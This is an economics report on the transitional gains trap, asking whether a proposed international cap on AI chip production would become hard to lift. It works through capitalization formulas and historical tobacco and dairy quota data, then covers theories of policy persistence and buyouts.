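# The transitional gains trap: why caps on scarce assets are hard to lift, and whether a cap on AI chips would be

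## What a cap on AI chips would be, and why it might need to end

The most capable artificial intelligence systems run on specialised processors called AI chips, which developers buy by the thousand and install in data centres. Since 2025, several groups that fear where AI is heading have proposed that governments limit what owners may do with these chips, where they may keep them, or how many can be made. The groups motivated by safety intend the limits to last only until somebody knows how to build stronger AI without disaster.

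Governments have capped taxis, tobacco and milk, and some of those caps lasted for decades, partly because people had paid for the right to operate under them and would have lost their money if the caps ended. The economist Gordon Tullock called this the transitional gains trap in 1975. Whether a cap on AI chips would produce one depends on what the cap limits and who holds the rights under it, and the proposals differ a good deal on both.

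Suppose a town lets at most 40 food carts trade on its streets. That is a cap, a legal limit on the total quantity of a good or activity. Each cart owner holds a permit, a transferable right to operate or produce under a cap. Suppose also that an owner clears $55,000 a year, and that without the cap, newcomers would join until owners cleared only $40,000, roughly what the same work pays elsewhere. The extra $15,000 is scarcity rent, the income a holder earns only because the cap keeps supply below demand. The cart itself is a capital good, a durable thing that people use to produce other things. Workshops can build more carts, but no more than 40 can trade unless the council issues more permits.

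An AI chip is a capital good, like the cart. A cap on chip production would therefore resemble a rule that lets the town's workshops build only five carts a year but requires no licence to trade. Scarcity would still raise somebody's income, but it is harder to tell in advance whether the gain would go to the owners of existing carts, the workshops, or whoever held the right to build.

### Why chips

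The safety rationale for a chip cap is that it would slow AI development until people can manage its dangers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, and expect companies to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at every cognitive task, before anyone knows how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend. They think this would plausibly end in human extinction. Many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent. Scher and colleagues reply that no government would accept a risk that large from a nuclear plant.

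Ideally a government would limit what AI models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Current methods for examining a model's inner workings are also too weak to verify anything reliably to another party, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors can count physical hardware, and the same brief lists computing power among the most promising places to check what developers are doing.

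AI chips also come from only a few firms. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce those chips, and two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require. China is developing its own supply chain, but Scher and colleagues still judge that governments could monitor production. Large numbers of finished chips are also hard to hide. Computing power is usually measured in H100s, Nvidia chips that cost about $30,000 each in 2025. A data centre with the power of 100,000 H100s is conspicuous because of its size and electricity use, and intelligence services could probably find one a tenth as large. Finding fewer than a hundred chips may be quite difficult.

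A fixed limit on hardware gives less protection every year, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed to train a model of given ability about threefold each year. The limit would hold up better if research slowed as well, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research too. Anyone who runs a chip cap for safety should expect pressure to tighten it for some time before anyone considers lifting it.

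### Training, tracking and output

The draft agreement of November 2025 would limit compute mainly by restricting training, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Countries that joined would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is lower than the 3 × 10^24 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval. Each approval would cover one training run, and the draft creates no stock of training rights that a company could buy, hold and resell.

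Tracking chips would help enforce the training limit. Within 120 days of the start, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips) and move it into a declared facility open to inspection. Private owners could keep legal title to their chips and continue running existing models. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States might use its power to take private property for public purposes, in which case the Constitution would require it to pay compensation.

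The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also begins with tracking. Forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo published this scenario, subtitled "Plan A", in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and move those to licensed data centres that each side can audit. They then set a ceiling on how capable AI models may be and raise it together, at the same rate. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and submit to inspection, and a buyer would need permission to resell.

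In this report, a chip cap is a limit on how many AI chips manufacturers may make. It goes further than the main provisions of either plan, which don't restrict how many chips exist. Under those provisions, a country could track every chip and forbid every large training run while its factories doubled their output each year.

Both plans nevertheless contain one. Under Article VI of the draft agreement, a council that at first consists of the United States and China may limit the total annual production of AI chips. The limit is meant to stop a country from stockpiling hardware, leaving the agreement and racing ahead. It should leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses. The draft doesn't specify a number or provide for tradable production quotas, so whoever applied the limit would still have to decide how much each factory could make. Scher and colleagues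 also considered banning new AI chips, but preferred monitored production because the chips could be valuable in safe applications.

In the Plan A scenario, participating countries cap their production of robots and computing power at fourfold growth a year, according to the scenario text quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong. By 2032 the American cap stands at 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* puts the increase in total computing power at about a hundredfold by 2033. Even a cap this high creates scarcity if people want more than it allows. In the scenario, AI has made both robots and chips so productive that permits become the bottleneck, and a permit for a single robot costs around $200,000.

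Governments would auction these permits and pay the proceeds to the public as a dividend, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, a summary of the scenario. The winning firms would hold the rights, and the treasury would collect much of the scarcity rent at the sale. In Alexander's account, the dividend starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later.

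Plan A includes a second, conditional cap on ordinary phones and laptops. It estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all such devices in the world today, linked together, and nobody could assemble that many in secret. That calculation would change if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that governments might then introduce cap-and-trade, fixing a total and letting firms trade shares of it. At present rates of growth, that point would come in the mid-2030s.

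Some people would go further than either plan. The Forethought essay leans towards a ban on new computing power and new chip factories, at least at first, while AI improves slowly through better software. One commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement would rather heavily restrict the supply of computing power than restrict algorithms, as the scenario does, and guesses that the supply restrictions alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

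*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a quite different scheme, which would limit the running of AI models but not training or chip production. Its aims are to reduce AI's energy use and help universities and small companies compete; safety is at most a side benefit. Regulators would give each large firm a free yearly allowance of power, A, for answering users' requests. The formula is A = O × B × C, where O is the firm's output in FLOP, B is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP, and C is a factor that regulators can adjust for a particular firm. A firm that uses less power per FLOP than the benchmark could sell its spare allowances or save them for later years.

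In their model, allowances would have value even to firms that got them for free, because a firm that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it. A firm that uses x units of computation bears a loss of x^−k from imperfect answers and a running cost of a per unit, so its best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). Once allowances trade at a price of b per unit, the best choice falls to x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the firm would use 10 units without the scheme and 5 if allowances cost 0.03 per unit. But the model takes b as given rather than deriving it from a fixed total. Each firm's free allowances also grow with its output, so the total could rise as the industry expands. In that form the scheme looks closer to a tradable efficiency standard than to a strict cap.

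As of December 2026, no government is known to have capped the output of AI chips. The nearest American precedent was the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025, since rescinded, which capped exports of computing power to most countries but did not limit how many chips manufacturers could make. In January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules for the sale of certain chips to China that require chipmakers to check who their customers are and have an outside laboratory confirm the chips' performance, which is a form of tracking rather than a cap. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and in Plan A's story the idea stays outside mainstream politics until 2028 or 2029.

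### How the limits would end

Scher and colleagues intend their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They suggest that evidence of this might include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These suggestions are in the explanatory part of the paper. The draft articles give the agreement unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years, and require consensus in the council for any amendment.

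Scher and colleagues count the consensus rule as a strength because it protects the limits against short-term pressure to relax them, but it would resist justified changes just as strongly. Unless the council had written an expiry date into a production limit, either Washington or Beijing could keep the limit in place by withholding consent, for any reason. Leaving would not help a country much, because it must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

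Plan A is more concerned about a deal that lasts too long. Alexander points out that arms-control treaties tend to break down (the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026), that a hidden 1.5 per cent of the world's chips might produce a dangerous system after somewhat more than a decade, and that better technology will eventually make dangerous training possible on modest hardware. The plan therefore sets a timetable in which AI capabilities rise quickly in the early 2030s and pause in the middle of the decade at about the level of the best human experts. Around 2040, governments hand certain powers over to AI systems if the systems have proved trustworthy by then. Even this end depends on judgement, since Alexander would wait until 2100 to build superintelligence if the trusted systems advised it. The timetable concerns how capable AI may become, and raising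 that limit would not by itself cancel the production permits that firms had bought.

The cap on phones and laptops has the clearest way to end of any of these measures. Manufacturers could redesign their chips so that nobody could train AI on them, and the redesigned chips would be exempt. The cap would then restrict less and less as firms switched over, without a vote to repeal it. Bornstein and Bedi give their allowances no end date or condition for ending. This matters less than it would in a safety measure, because they want a lasting change in how efficiently firms use energy.

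Forethought's case for starting with a ban on new hardware depends on how easily a government could lift it. If the ban turned out to be a mistake, the essay argues, countries could bring more computing power online, although that would take a while. If allowing new hardware turned out to be the mistake, correcting it would mean destroying data centres and factories, which people would be very reluctant to do because the assets are so valuable. That is a fair point about the owners of new data centres, but a ban would also make existing chips more valuable, so their owners would have a similar reason to resist lifting it.

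## How scarcity value enters the price of an asset

In the town with 40 food carts, each trading permit brings its owner $15,000 a year in scarcity rent. A newcomer has to buy a permit from an existing owner, who won't give up that income for nothing. The permit's price therefore depends on the rent buyers expect it to bring in over future years, an effect economists call capitalization.

The simplest case is a permit that lasts for ever. Suppose its scarcity rent, R, is $50,000 a year, and buyers could earn 5 per cent a year on other investments, which is the discount rate, r. The permit's price, P, is then R/r, or $50,000 / 0.05 = $1,000,000, because at that price the permit also yields 5 per cent. If it cost less, buyers would bid the price up, and if it cost more, they would invest elsewhere.

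### Pricing the chance of repeal

Buyers may doubt that the cap will last. Let λ be the chance in any year that the government ends it and the permit becomes worthless. Someone who pays P collects R at the end of the year and then, with probability 1 − λ, still owns a permit worth P. If buyers care only about the average outcome, they will bid until the permit does as well on average as their other investments:

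P × (1 + r) = R + (1 − λ) × P

Taking (1 − λ) × P from both sides leaves P × (r + λ) = R, which gives the price:

P = R / (r + λ)

If λ is 5 per cent, the permit in the example sells for $500,000, half of what it would fetch if everyone thought the cap permanent. If λ is 20 per cent, it sells for $200,000.

The buyer who pays $500,000 collects $50,000 a year, a yield of 10 per cent. Half of that compensates for the risk of repeal, since a one-in-twenty chance each year of losing $500,000 means an average loss of $25,000 a year. The other $25,000 is the 5 per cent that the money would have earned elsewhere. The purchase will turn out well if the cap survives for decades, but the buyer will lose nearly all the money if the cap ends in the second year.

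Barichello (1984), in *Analyzing an Agricultural Marketing Quota*, uses a slightly different version for Canadian farm quotas, which are permits to sell a set amount of milk, eggs or poultry. He assumes that the owner also loses the current year's rent when the scheme ends, and he lets the rent grow at a yearly rate g:

P = (1 − λ)R / (r + λ − g)

The first change lowers the price in the example only slightly, from $500,000 to $475,000. Growth has a larger effect, raising the price to about $680,000 if buyers expect the rent to rise by 3 per cent a year.

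In either version, the price can change a lot while the rent stays the same. An owner who paid $500,000 gains another $500,000 if buyers become convinced that the cap is permanent. A chip cap that everyone expected to end soon would put much less money at stake than one with the same yearly rents that everyone expected to last.

### Rent and other earnings

Only the scarcity rent belongs in R. A cart owner who clears $55,000 earns $40,000 of it by working, so the rent is $15,000. An exceptional cook might clear $70,000, but the extra income comes from her skill, which she could take to another town, so nobody buying her permit would pay for it. The cart should sell for about what a workshop charges to build another. An owner who bought her permit at the going price may record the $15,000 as profit, but it is only the return on what she paid for the permit. *Nobody wins when there are too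 few taxis*, by the economist John Kay, describes the same thing among taxi drivers, whose loan payments for a licence absorb what they gain from higher fares.

Leasing makes the division easier to see, because the person who does the work pays the rent to someone else. Seagraves and Williams (1981), in *Returns to Investors in Flue-Cured Tobacco Allotments 1975-1980*, drew up a budget for an efficient North Carolina grower who leased the right to grow tobacco. In their budget, the grower earned $3.75 an hour for labour and $299 an acre for management, after paying the owner of the right 48 cents a pound.

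Under a farm quota, the rent on the right to produce one more unit is the selling price less the cost of producing that unit. *Regional Economic Analysis of Milk Quota Reform in the EU* (Witzke, Kempen and colleagues, 2009) defines it this way for milk. The rent is zero where farmers don't want to produce as much as their quotas allow. Barichello points out that a farmer already in a quota scheme won't pay more for additional quota just because the scheme keeps prices stable, since he gets that benefit anyway.

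A high price can also come from a speculative bubble, in which people pay more than the expected rents justify because they hope to resell at a higher price. North American farmland prices boomed in the 1970s while farm incomes lagged, then fell sharply in the early 1980s. *Capitalization in Canadian Agriculture* (Barichello and Klein, 2005) lists bubbles among the possible reasons why simple formulas fail to track land prices. Comparing the price with R/r, the most that a constant rent could justify even if the cap were permanent, can help identify a bubble. In the example, only rising rents or a bubble could explain a permit price of $1,200,000. A rise from $300,000 to $500,000 could happen just because buyers had become more confident that the cap would last.

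### Tobacco quotas

American tobacco provides an unusually long record of such prices. In 1934 the federal government began to limit how many acres of flue-cured tobacco, a type used in cigarettes, each farm could grow. This limit was called the farm's allotment. Farmers could sell an allotment only with the farm, so it had no separate price. Seagraves and Manning, in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Allotment Values and Uncertainty, 1934-1962*, compared land values across 20 counties in eastern North Carolina to estimate how much the right to grow each pound of tobacco added to the value of land. They calculated the yearly rent separately by subtracting the cost of labour, land and supplies from revenue. The table gives their averages in cents per pound, adjusted for inflation to 1957–59 dollars.

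| Years | Yearly rent | Price of the right to grow one pound | Rent as a share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934–42 | 19.2 | 34.5 | 56% |
| 1943–52 | 25.6 | 63.5 | 40% |
| 1953–62 | 23.7 | 151.2 | 16% |

Between the second period and the third, the rent fell by 7 per cent and the price rose by 138 per cent. *Capitalized Values of Tobacco Allotments and the Rate of Return* (Seagraves, 1969) reports that the yearly return dropped from about 75 per cent in 1944–46, when the programme first became really effective, to 16 per cent in 1957–62. Seagraves attributes the drop to a large increase in investors' confidence. The interest rate on new farm loans rose from 4 to 6 per cent over those years, so cheaper borrowing can't be the reason.

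The price of the right to grow tobacco in 1962 doesn't look like a bubble. The right to grow a pound cost $1.75 and earned 23.5 cents a year. At 6 per cent interest, a permanent income of that size would have been worth $3.92. Buyers paid less than half of that because they risked losing the income.

Expectations can hold up an asset's price even when the rent falls. When growers voted in 1939 to end the acreage controls, the rent fell from 6.5 cents a pound to less than half a cent, but the estimated value of an allotment fell only from 29.4 to 19.6 cents. Buyers were presumably paying for the chance that the controls would return. Tightening the controls later raised rents. The bulletin Agricultural Letter reported that allotment values per acre rose 75 to 90 per cent between 1954 and 1957, as the government cut allotments by a third and yields and income per acre improved.

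The exact percentages are less certain than the trend. By 1963 farmers could lease allotments from each other, and in two of the main tobacco counties they paid 17 to 18 cents a pound. The estimated sale price across the 20 counties that year was $1.86 a pound, so the yield was just under 10 per cent. The earlier figures may therefore overstate both the rent and the discount for repeal.

Confidence later fell again. Seagraves and Williams found that rents rose from 8.7 per cent of allotment values in 1976 to 14.2 per cent in 1980, because the price of an allotment fell by about a third while rents barely changed after inflation. The government also cut the amount that each farm could sell by about a fifth in the second half of the decade. An owner who leased out an allotment from 1975 to 1980 lost about 5 per cent a year in real terms, even after counting the rent. When a yield is high because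 buyers expect losses, it is a poor guide to what an owner will earn.

Kentucky's quota for burley, the other main American type of tobacco, sold for even fewer years' rent. The Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress* reports that it sold for an average of $2.58 a pound in 2001 and leased for 62 cents, a yield of 24 per cent. With a discount rate of 5 per cent and no expected growth, λ is about 19 per cent. The report expresses this as a horizon, the number of years of rent that would justify the price, of about five years.

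Congress ended the programme in 2004, so buyers were about right to expect it to end soon, although owners received compensation. But buyers in 2001 also had reason to fear further cuts in quotas, which had fallen sharply since 1997. Temporary aid was also helping growers pay higher rents, which would have raised the yield even if the chance of repeal had not changed.

### Milk and poultry quotas

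Barichello measured the rent more directly in British Columbia, where dairy farmers received a high price for fresh milk within their quotas and a lower price for the rest. Until 1975 there was no effective limit on the rest, and farmers produced on average 29 per cent more than their quotas. They would probably not have done this unless the lower price covered the cost of an additional litre, so the gap between the two prices was the rent on a litre of quota. Between 1971 and 1975 this rent averaged about 32 per cent of the quota's sale price. Barichello calculates λ at about 20 per cent, assuming a discount rate of 8 per cent and growth of 3.2 per cent.

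In 1980 Ontario's milk exchange sold quota in two forms. Buyers of unused quota could sell milk that year and every year after, while buyers of used quota had to wait until the next year to start. The difference in price was therefore one year's rent, which could be observed without estimating farmers' costs. It averaged 10.25 cents a litre, when unused quota cost 35.95 cents. After a small adjustment for tax, the yield was 29 per cent, and Barichello puts λ at 18 per cent.

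Barichello's figures for poultry are weaker. Ontario egg quota leased for about 18 per cent of its price and chicken quota for 15 per cent. He assumes that buyers expected gains of 10 and 14 per cent a year, which brings λ close to its values for milk. Buyers probably did not expect such gains for long. If they expected none, the same calculation gives a λ of about 8 per cent for eggs and 6 per cent for chicken.

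Economists had often estimated the rent by multiplying a quota's price by the bank interest rate, which ignores the risk of repeal and so understates the rent. For British Columbia's milk in 1980, that method gives $11.57 per hundred litres. Barichello's formula, which accounts for that risk, gives $20.73, almost half of the $42.16 that farmers received for the milk. A quota can therefore cost consumers a lot each year even when its price looks modest.

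The discount has also changed with policy. Barichello and Klein report that the risk implied by Canadian milk quota prices fell by about half after 1995, when a trade agreement fixed the main terms of dairy policy.

Ordinary investment risk might explain some of these high yields. Farmers often have most of their wealth in one business, and if quota income falls whenever farm income falls, they will want a higher return for owning quota. Sumner and Wilson (2005) tested this in *Capitalization of Farm Policy Benefits and the Rate of Return*, using monthly data on California dairy quota from 1970 to 1998. This quota gave its owner a larger share of the state's pooled milk revenue but didn't limit production. It returned about 27 per cent a year, including changes in its price, while a broad index of American shares returned about half as much.

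Sumner and Wilson found almost no relation between returns on the quota and returns on shares. Monthly income from quota, relative to its price, tended to be higher when profit margins on milk were lower, so owning quota made a dairy farmer's income steadier. That should have made farmers willing to accept a lower return. Sumner and Wilson conclude that fear of a damaging policy change is a plausible explanation, though they did not measure it directly.

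I would be wrong to read λ as a forecast of outright repeal, however.

It covers any event that would reduce the rent. A 40 per cent yearly chance that the rent halves lowers the price as much as a 20 per cent yearly chance that it disappears. If British Columbia's quotas had faced a one-in-five chance of abolition every year from 1975, their chance of lasting until 2005 would have been about 1 in 800. Canadian farmers were still trading milk quota in 2005. Either buyers had been far too pessimistic, or much of the discount came from something else.

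### When the formula misleads

From a lease price and a sale price, an economist can calculate only the sum r + λ − g. To find λ, the economist must supply the other two numbers, and the discount rate is often a guess. Barichello chose 8 per cent and tested values from 6 to 10. If dairy farmers needed a return of 20 per cent, his estimate of λ would fall from 20 to about 11 per cent.

They might have needed one because credit was short. A dairy farm in British Columbia could have well over $1 million in assets, and the rules often prevented farmers from selling shares to outsiders. Farmers and their bankers also talked about quota in terms of a short payback period. If banks refuse to lend more than four years' rent, the price may stay near that level however secure the cap is. Barichello and Klein report that credit limits had no important effect on farmland prices across whole markets,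 which is some evidence against this explanation. But farmland is better collateral than a right the government can abolish, so the result may not apply to quota.

In a thin market, where few sales take place, one hurried seller can shift the average price. Rules on transfers make this worse. Buyers of milk quota in British Columbia had to keep it for five years, and tobacco growers in the 1960s could lease allotments only within their own county. In 1963 the rent was about 10 cents a pound in one North Carolina county and 18 cents in another, so no single value of R applied to the whole state. *Restricting the Market for Quota* (Rucker, Thurman and Sumner, 1995) found that limits on transferring tobacco quota caused little deadweight loss (the value lost when rules block trades that both sides want) but substantially changed who gained and who lost.

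A ceiling on permit prices can make the formula's estimate of λ badly wrong. Suppose the permit in the example would sell for $500,000, but the government forbids any sale above $200,000. The yield becomes 25 per cent, and the formula gives a λ of 20 per cent when the true figure is 5. The missing $300,000 might go to whoever reached the front of a queue, or be paid secretly. Where officials hand out permits and forbid sales, there is no price to observe, even though the rent may be large. British Columbia allocated its industrial milk quota this way, and farmers wanted so much more of it that some produced beyond their limits despite heavy penalties.

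Even with these problems, the formula works better for quotas than for land. Most of the statistical studies of farmland that Barichello and Klein reviewed rejected the simplest version of the formula, probably because people also value land for other reasons, such as having a pleasant place to live or the prospect of selling to a developer. A quota is worth only the income the policy creates. None of the quota studies they surveyed gave evidence against pricing a quota by its expected rents.

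Seagraves and Manning concluded from the tobacco prices that a government cannot make investors more confident in a cap and also preserve high returns for those who buy in later, because confidence raises the price later buyers must pay. Writing in 1967, they expected the public to grow more sympathetic to younger farmers who had borrowed to buy allotments at high prices. They thought this sympathy might protect the programme and make its future more certain, which would raise the price further.

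## Tullock's trap and the puzzle of the missing buyout

A farmer who borrowed to buy a tobacco allotment in the 1960s had a lot to lose if the programme ended, although the big gains had gone to earlier owners. Gordon Tullock (1975) described this problem in general terms in *The Transitional Gains Trap*. He wanted to explain why so many government programmes that seem designed to help an industry leave the people in it no better off.

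Tullock's main example was taxis, but the town with 40 food carts works just as well. Suppose the council imposes the limit and gives a free permit to everyone who already runs a cart. Each permit brings in $15,000 a year in scarcity rent, so at a discount rate of 5 per cent and a 5 per cent yearly chance of repeal, it is worth $150,000. Each original owner has gained that amount without doing anything. This is a transitional gain, which goes only once, to whoever holds the asset when the cap is imposed or begins to bind.

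Over the next 20 years the original owners sell their permits and retire. Kay describes how a New York taxi driver who started after the Second World War and retired in the 1990s could have lived on the increase in the value of his permit. By the time anyone thinks of lifting the cap, he has spent the money, and the city can't fairly ask for it back.

The newcomers are full-price buyers, meaning they bought the asset after its price had risen to include the scarcity rent. Suppose one of them borrows the whole $150,000 at 8 per cent. She clears $55,000 a year from her cart and pays $12,000 in interest, which leaves $43,000, not much more than the $40,000 the same work would pay without a cap. If the council lifts the cap, she earns $40,000 and still owes $12,000 a year on a permit that is now worthless. She gains little from the cap, but she will fight repeal as hard as someone who gains a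 lot.

The argument depends on several conditions:

- The cap is tight enough to create a scarcity rent.
- The rent goes to whoever owns some asset that people can buy and sell.
- Buyers expect the rent to last long enough that they pay a substantial price for the asset.
- Much of the asset has passed from the original holders to full-price buyers.
- Lifting the cap would destroy most of the asset's value, and nobody would make up the loss.
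- The owners have enough political influence to stop repeal.

The asset doesn't have to be a formal permit. Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, quotes a newspaper report that a job as a junior engineer in an Indian development authority cost a bribe of 10 million rupees. The engineer recovers the money by collecting bribes from builders. The price of the job already includes most of what he will collect, so a reform that ended the bribes would wipe out what he regards as an investment.

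Some assets would gain value if the programme behind them ended. *Transitional Gains and Transfers* (Tullock, 1986) considers the first graduates of South Carolina's state university, whose degrees were valuable partly because so few people had one. Closing the university later would have hurt the students enrolled at the time, but existing degrees would slowly have become scarcer. Tullock thought this case was very nearly unique.

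### Does it matter who paid?

A reader commenting at Econlib (2018) objected, asking why the new owner of a cornfield would fight harder than the previous one to keep a rule that forces fuel companies to use ethanol. Money already spent is a sunk cost, and it shouldn't affect how much the owner would spend to keep the rule. In the town, an original owner who still holds a permit would lose $150,000 from repeal, the same as someone who bought a permit last week.

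The objection is right about the money at stake, but sales can still change the politics. A buyer with a loan may go bankrupt where an original owner would only be less wealthy. People also tend to resent losing something they paid for more than a windfall. Sales probably have their largest effect on everyone else, because voters who would happily take back a gift may hesitate to ruin somebody who bought a legal permit at the going price. The Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap* emphasises this point, arguing that the trap leaves no fair way out of an unfair programme.

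The trap is partly about fairness. If the first owners still held every permit, they would resist repeal, but a government could reply that they had already enjoyed years of extra income at the public's expense. It can't say that to later owners, who paid for that income in advance when they bought their permits.

### Other reasons why bad policies last

The best-known alternative explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in the 1960s that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with little at stake. The 40 cart owners share $600,000 a year in scarcity rent, or $15,000 each, and can all meet in one room. If 60,000 residents buy from the carts, the rent costs each of them about $10 a year, which isn't worth an evening at a council meeting.

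Olson's argument applies just as well if no permit has ever changed hands. It also fills a gap in Tullock's, which explains why the owners would still care about the cap after the windfall has gone, but not how 40 of them could win when 60,000 people would normally outvote them.

Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik offered a different explanation in 1991, based on uncertainty about who will gain from a reform. Suppose 100 people vote on a change that would make 60 of them $100 richer and 40 of them $100 poorer. Of the 60 winners, 45 already know they will gain. The other 55 voters know only that 15 of them will gain and 40 will lose, so each expects to lose about $45 on average. The reform fails by 55 votes to 45, although 60 people would have been glad of it afterwards. This could explain why voters reject a broad trade reform, but it fits a cap with permits less well, because the council has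 a list of everyone whose permit would become worthless.

A third possibility is that people adapt to a policy. Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, develop a theory in which a policy leads its beneficiaries to act in ways that make them willing to pay more to keep it. If the town subsidised food carts for a year, some owners who would have found other work might stay and buy expensive ovens. They would then want the subsidy more at the end of the year than at the start, even if nobody had bought or sold a permit. The ovens also use up real resources, whereas the sale of a permit only moves money from one person to another.

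The published version, Coate and Morris (1999), adds that voters may refuse to support a temporarily useful policy because they expect it to outlast its usefulness. This may prevent a government that can't end its policies from adopting some good ones.

These explanations can all be true of the same cap, but they suggest different remedies. Better information about who would gain might win the vote in Fernandez and Rodrik's case. It wouldn't help a cart owner who knows precisely what she would lose, and the obvious solution for her is to pay her for the loss.

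### Wittman's objection

A buyout is a payment to permit holders in exchange for ending a cap. The economist Donald Wittman argued in 1989 that competition between politicians should lead democracies to efficient policies, because a politician can win votes by showing people a reform that would make them better off. As Munger explains, Gary Becker had reached a similar conclusion in 1983 by looking at pressure groups, which have reason to replace a wasteful policy with a less wasteful one. The economics blog Offsetting Behaviour applies Wittman's reasoning to Tullock's trap. If ending a cap creates more value than the holders lose, the winners can compensate the holders in full and still be better off, so the puzzle is why they don't.

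A simple example shows how much money there would be to share. Suppose buyers will pay p = 100 − Q dollars per unit when sellers supply Q units a year, and each unit costs $40 to supply. Without a cap, competition brings the price down to $40 and people buy 60 units a year. A cap of 40 units raises the price to $60, so permit holders collect $20 on each unit, or $800 a year.

Lifting the cap saves customers $20 on each of the 40 units they already buy, a total of $800. They also buy 20 more units. The first of these is worth nearly $60 to its buyer and the last is worth $40, so customers gain an average of $10 on each, or $200 in total. They therefore gain $1,000 a year, while the holders lose $800. The $200 difference is the deadweight loss from the cap, and it is the most that could be left after a buyout. Capitalization turns these yearly amounts into lump sums, but the comparison stays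 the same if customers and holders use the same discount rate and expect the cap to last equally long.

The surplus vanishes if raising each dollar of compensation wastes 25 cents, since $800 of compensation would then cost the public $1,000. Taxes cause some waste because they discourage work and trades that would otherwise be worthwhile. A tax on the capped good itself would waste exactly 25 cents per dollar here. The lowest tax that raises $800 a year is $20 a unit, which returns the price to $60 and sales to 40 units, leaving customers no better off than before. A tax spread over many goods would probably do less damage.

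Offsetting Behaviour nevertheless proposes a tax of this kind for Canadian dairy. The government would abolish the quotas and import tariffs, issue bonds to buy out the farmers, and repay the debt with a tax on dairy products. Milk should end up slightly cheaper than before, according to the blog. This can work because permits usually cost less than a guaranteed income of the same size. In the example, with a 5 per cent discount rate and a 5 per cent yearly chance of repeal, the permits are worth $8,000 in total. Borrowing that sum at 5 per cent would cost the government $400 a year in interest. A tax of about $7.64 a unit would cover the interest, and the price would fall from $60 to $47.64.

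The surplus left after a buyout also depends on how tight the cap is. The table uses the same market with different caps, and the last column gives how much waste per dollar of compensation would eliminate the surplus.

| Cap in units | Customers gain | Holders lose | Left over | Waste that uses it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $550 | $500 | $50 | 10 cents |
| 40 | $1,000 | $800 | $200 | 25 cents |
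| 30 | $1,350 | $900 | $450 | 50 cents |
| 20 | $1,600 | $800 | $800 | $1 |

A mild cap may survive because it does too little harm to be worth buying out. If demand grows while the cap stays fixed, the harm grows faster than the rent, so a buyout may become worthwhile.

Governments can sometimes compensate holders with new permits instead of cash. Kay reports that Dublin gave new taxi licences to established operators, who could sell them to people entering the trade. In the example, a government could double a cap of 20 by giving holders a second permit for each one they owned. The holders' total rent would stay at $800 and customers would gain $600. But the method stops working as the cap gets looser. Raising the cap from 40 to 50 would cut the total rent from $800 to $500, so the holders would lose even if they received every new permit. Kay also thought that Dublin's solution reduced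 the problem but did not eliminate it.

The economist George Stigler took the absence of a buyout as evidence that one wouldn't be worthwhile. Boudreaux recalls a lecture he heard as a law student, in which Stigler discussed government help for American sugar farmers. Stigler argued that buying off the sugar lobby must cost consumers more than it was worth, because otherwise they would already have done it. It is hard to see what could count against this argument, since it would make every cap efficient until a government lifted it.

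### Why the deal may not happen

One reply to Wittman is that voters dislike payments they can see. Most people don't notice a transfer that reaches farmers through the price of milk, but they would notice a cheque. In 1986 Tullock asked why governments so rarely just give cash to the groups they favour. Economists at the University of Chicago had long joked that the government could make farmers richer and save taxpayers money by replacing farm programmes with cash. Tullock thought that open payments to well-organised groups were "too blatant" to get through in a democracy, so supporters of a transfer need a complicated programme to obscure who is paying whom.

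Tullock also blamed ignorance. When Alaska suddenly had more oil revenue than it could sensibly spend, the state considered distributing the money to residents but paid them only a small part of it. He would have given each resident a certificate for a share of future royalties, which the resident could sell. Officials and outside experts generally preferred development projects and public services, which also employed people like themselves.

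The dairy proposal has both problems. Offsetting Behaviour describes farmers' votes as less of a worry than television advertisements that frighten people about imported milk, shown to viewers who don't understand how milk could get cheaper with a new tax on it. One of the blog's readers compares a quota owner to an employee who does very little work. The employee could offer to work harder for a raise that would still leave the company better off, but the offer would reveal how much he had been slacking, so he does better by keeping quiet.

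Visibility can't be the whole explanation, since Congress openly paid tobacco quota owners in 2004. It probably better explains why holders don't propose buyouts than why governments don't carry them out.

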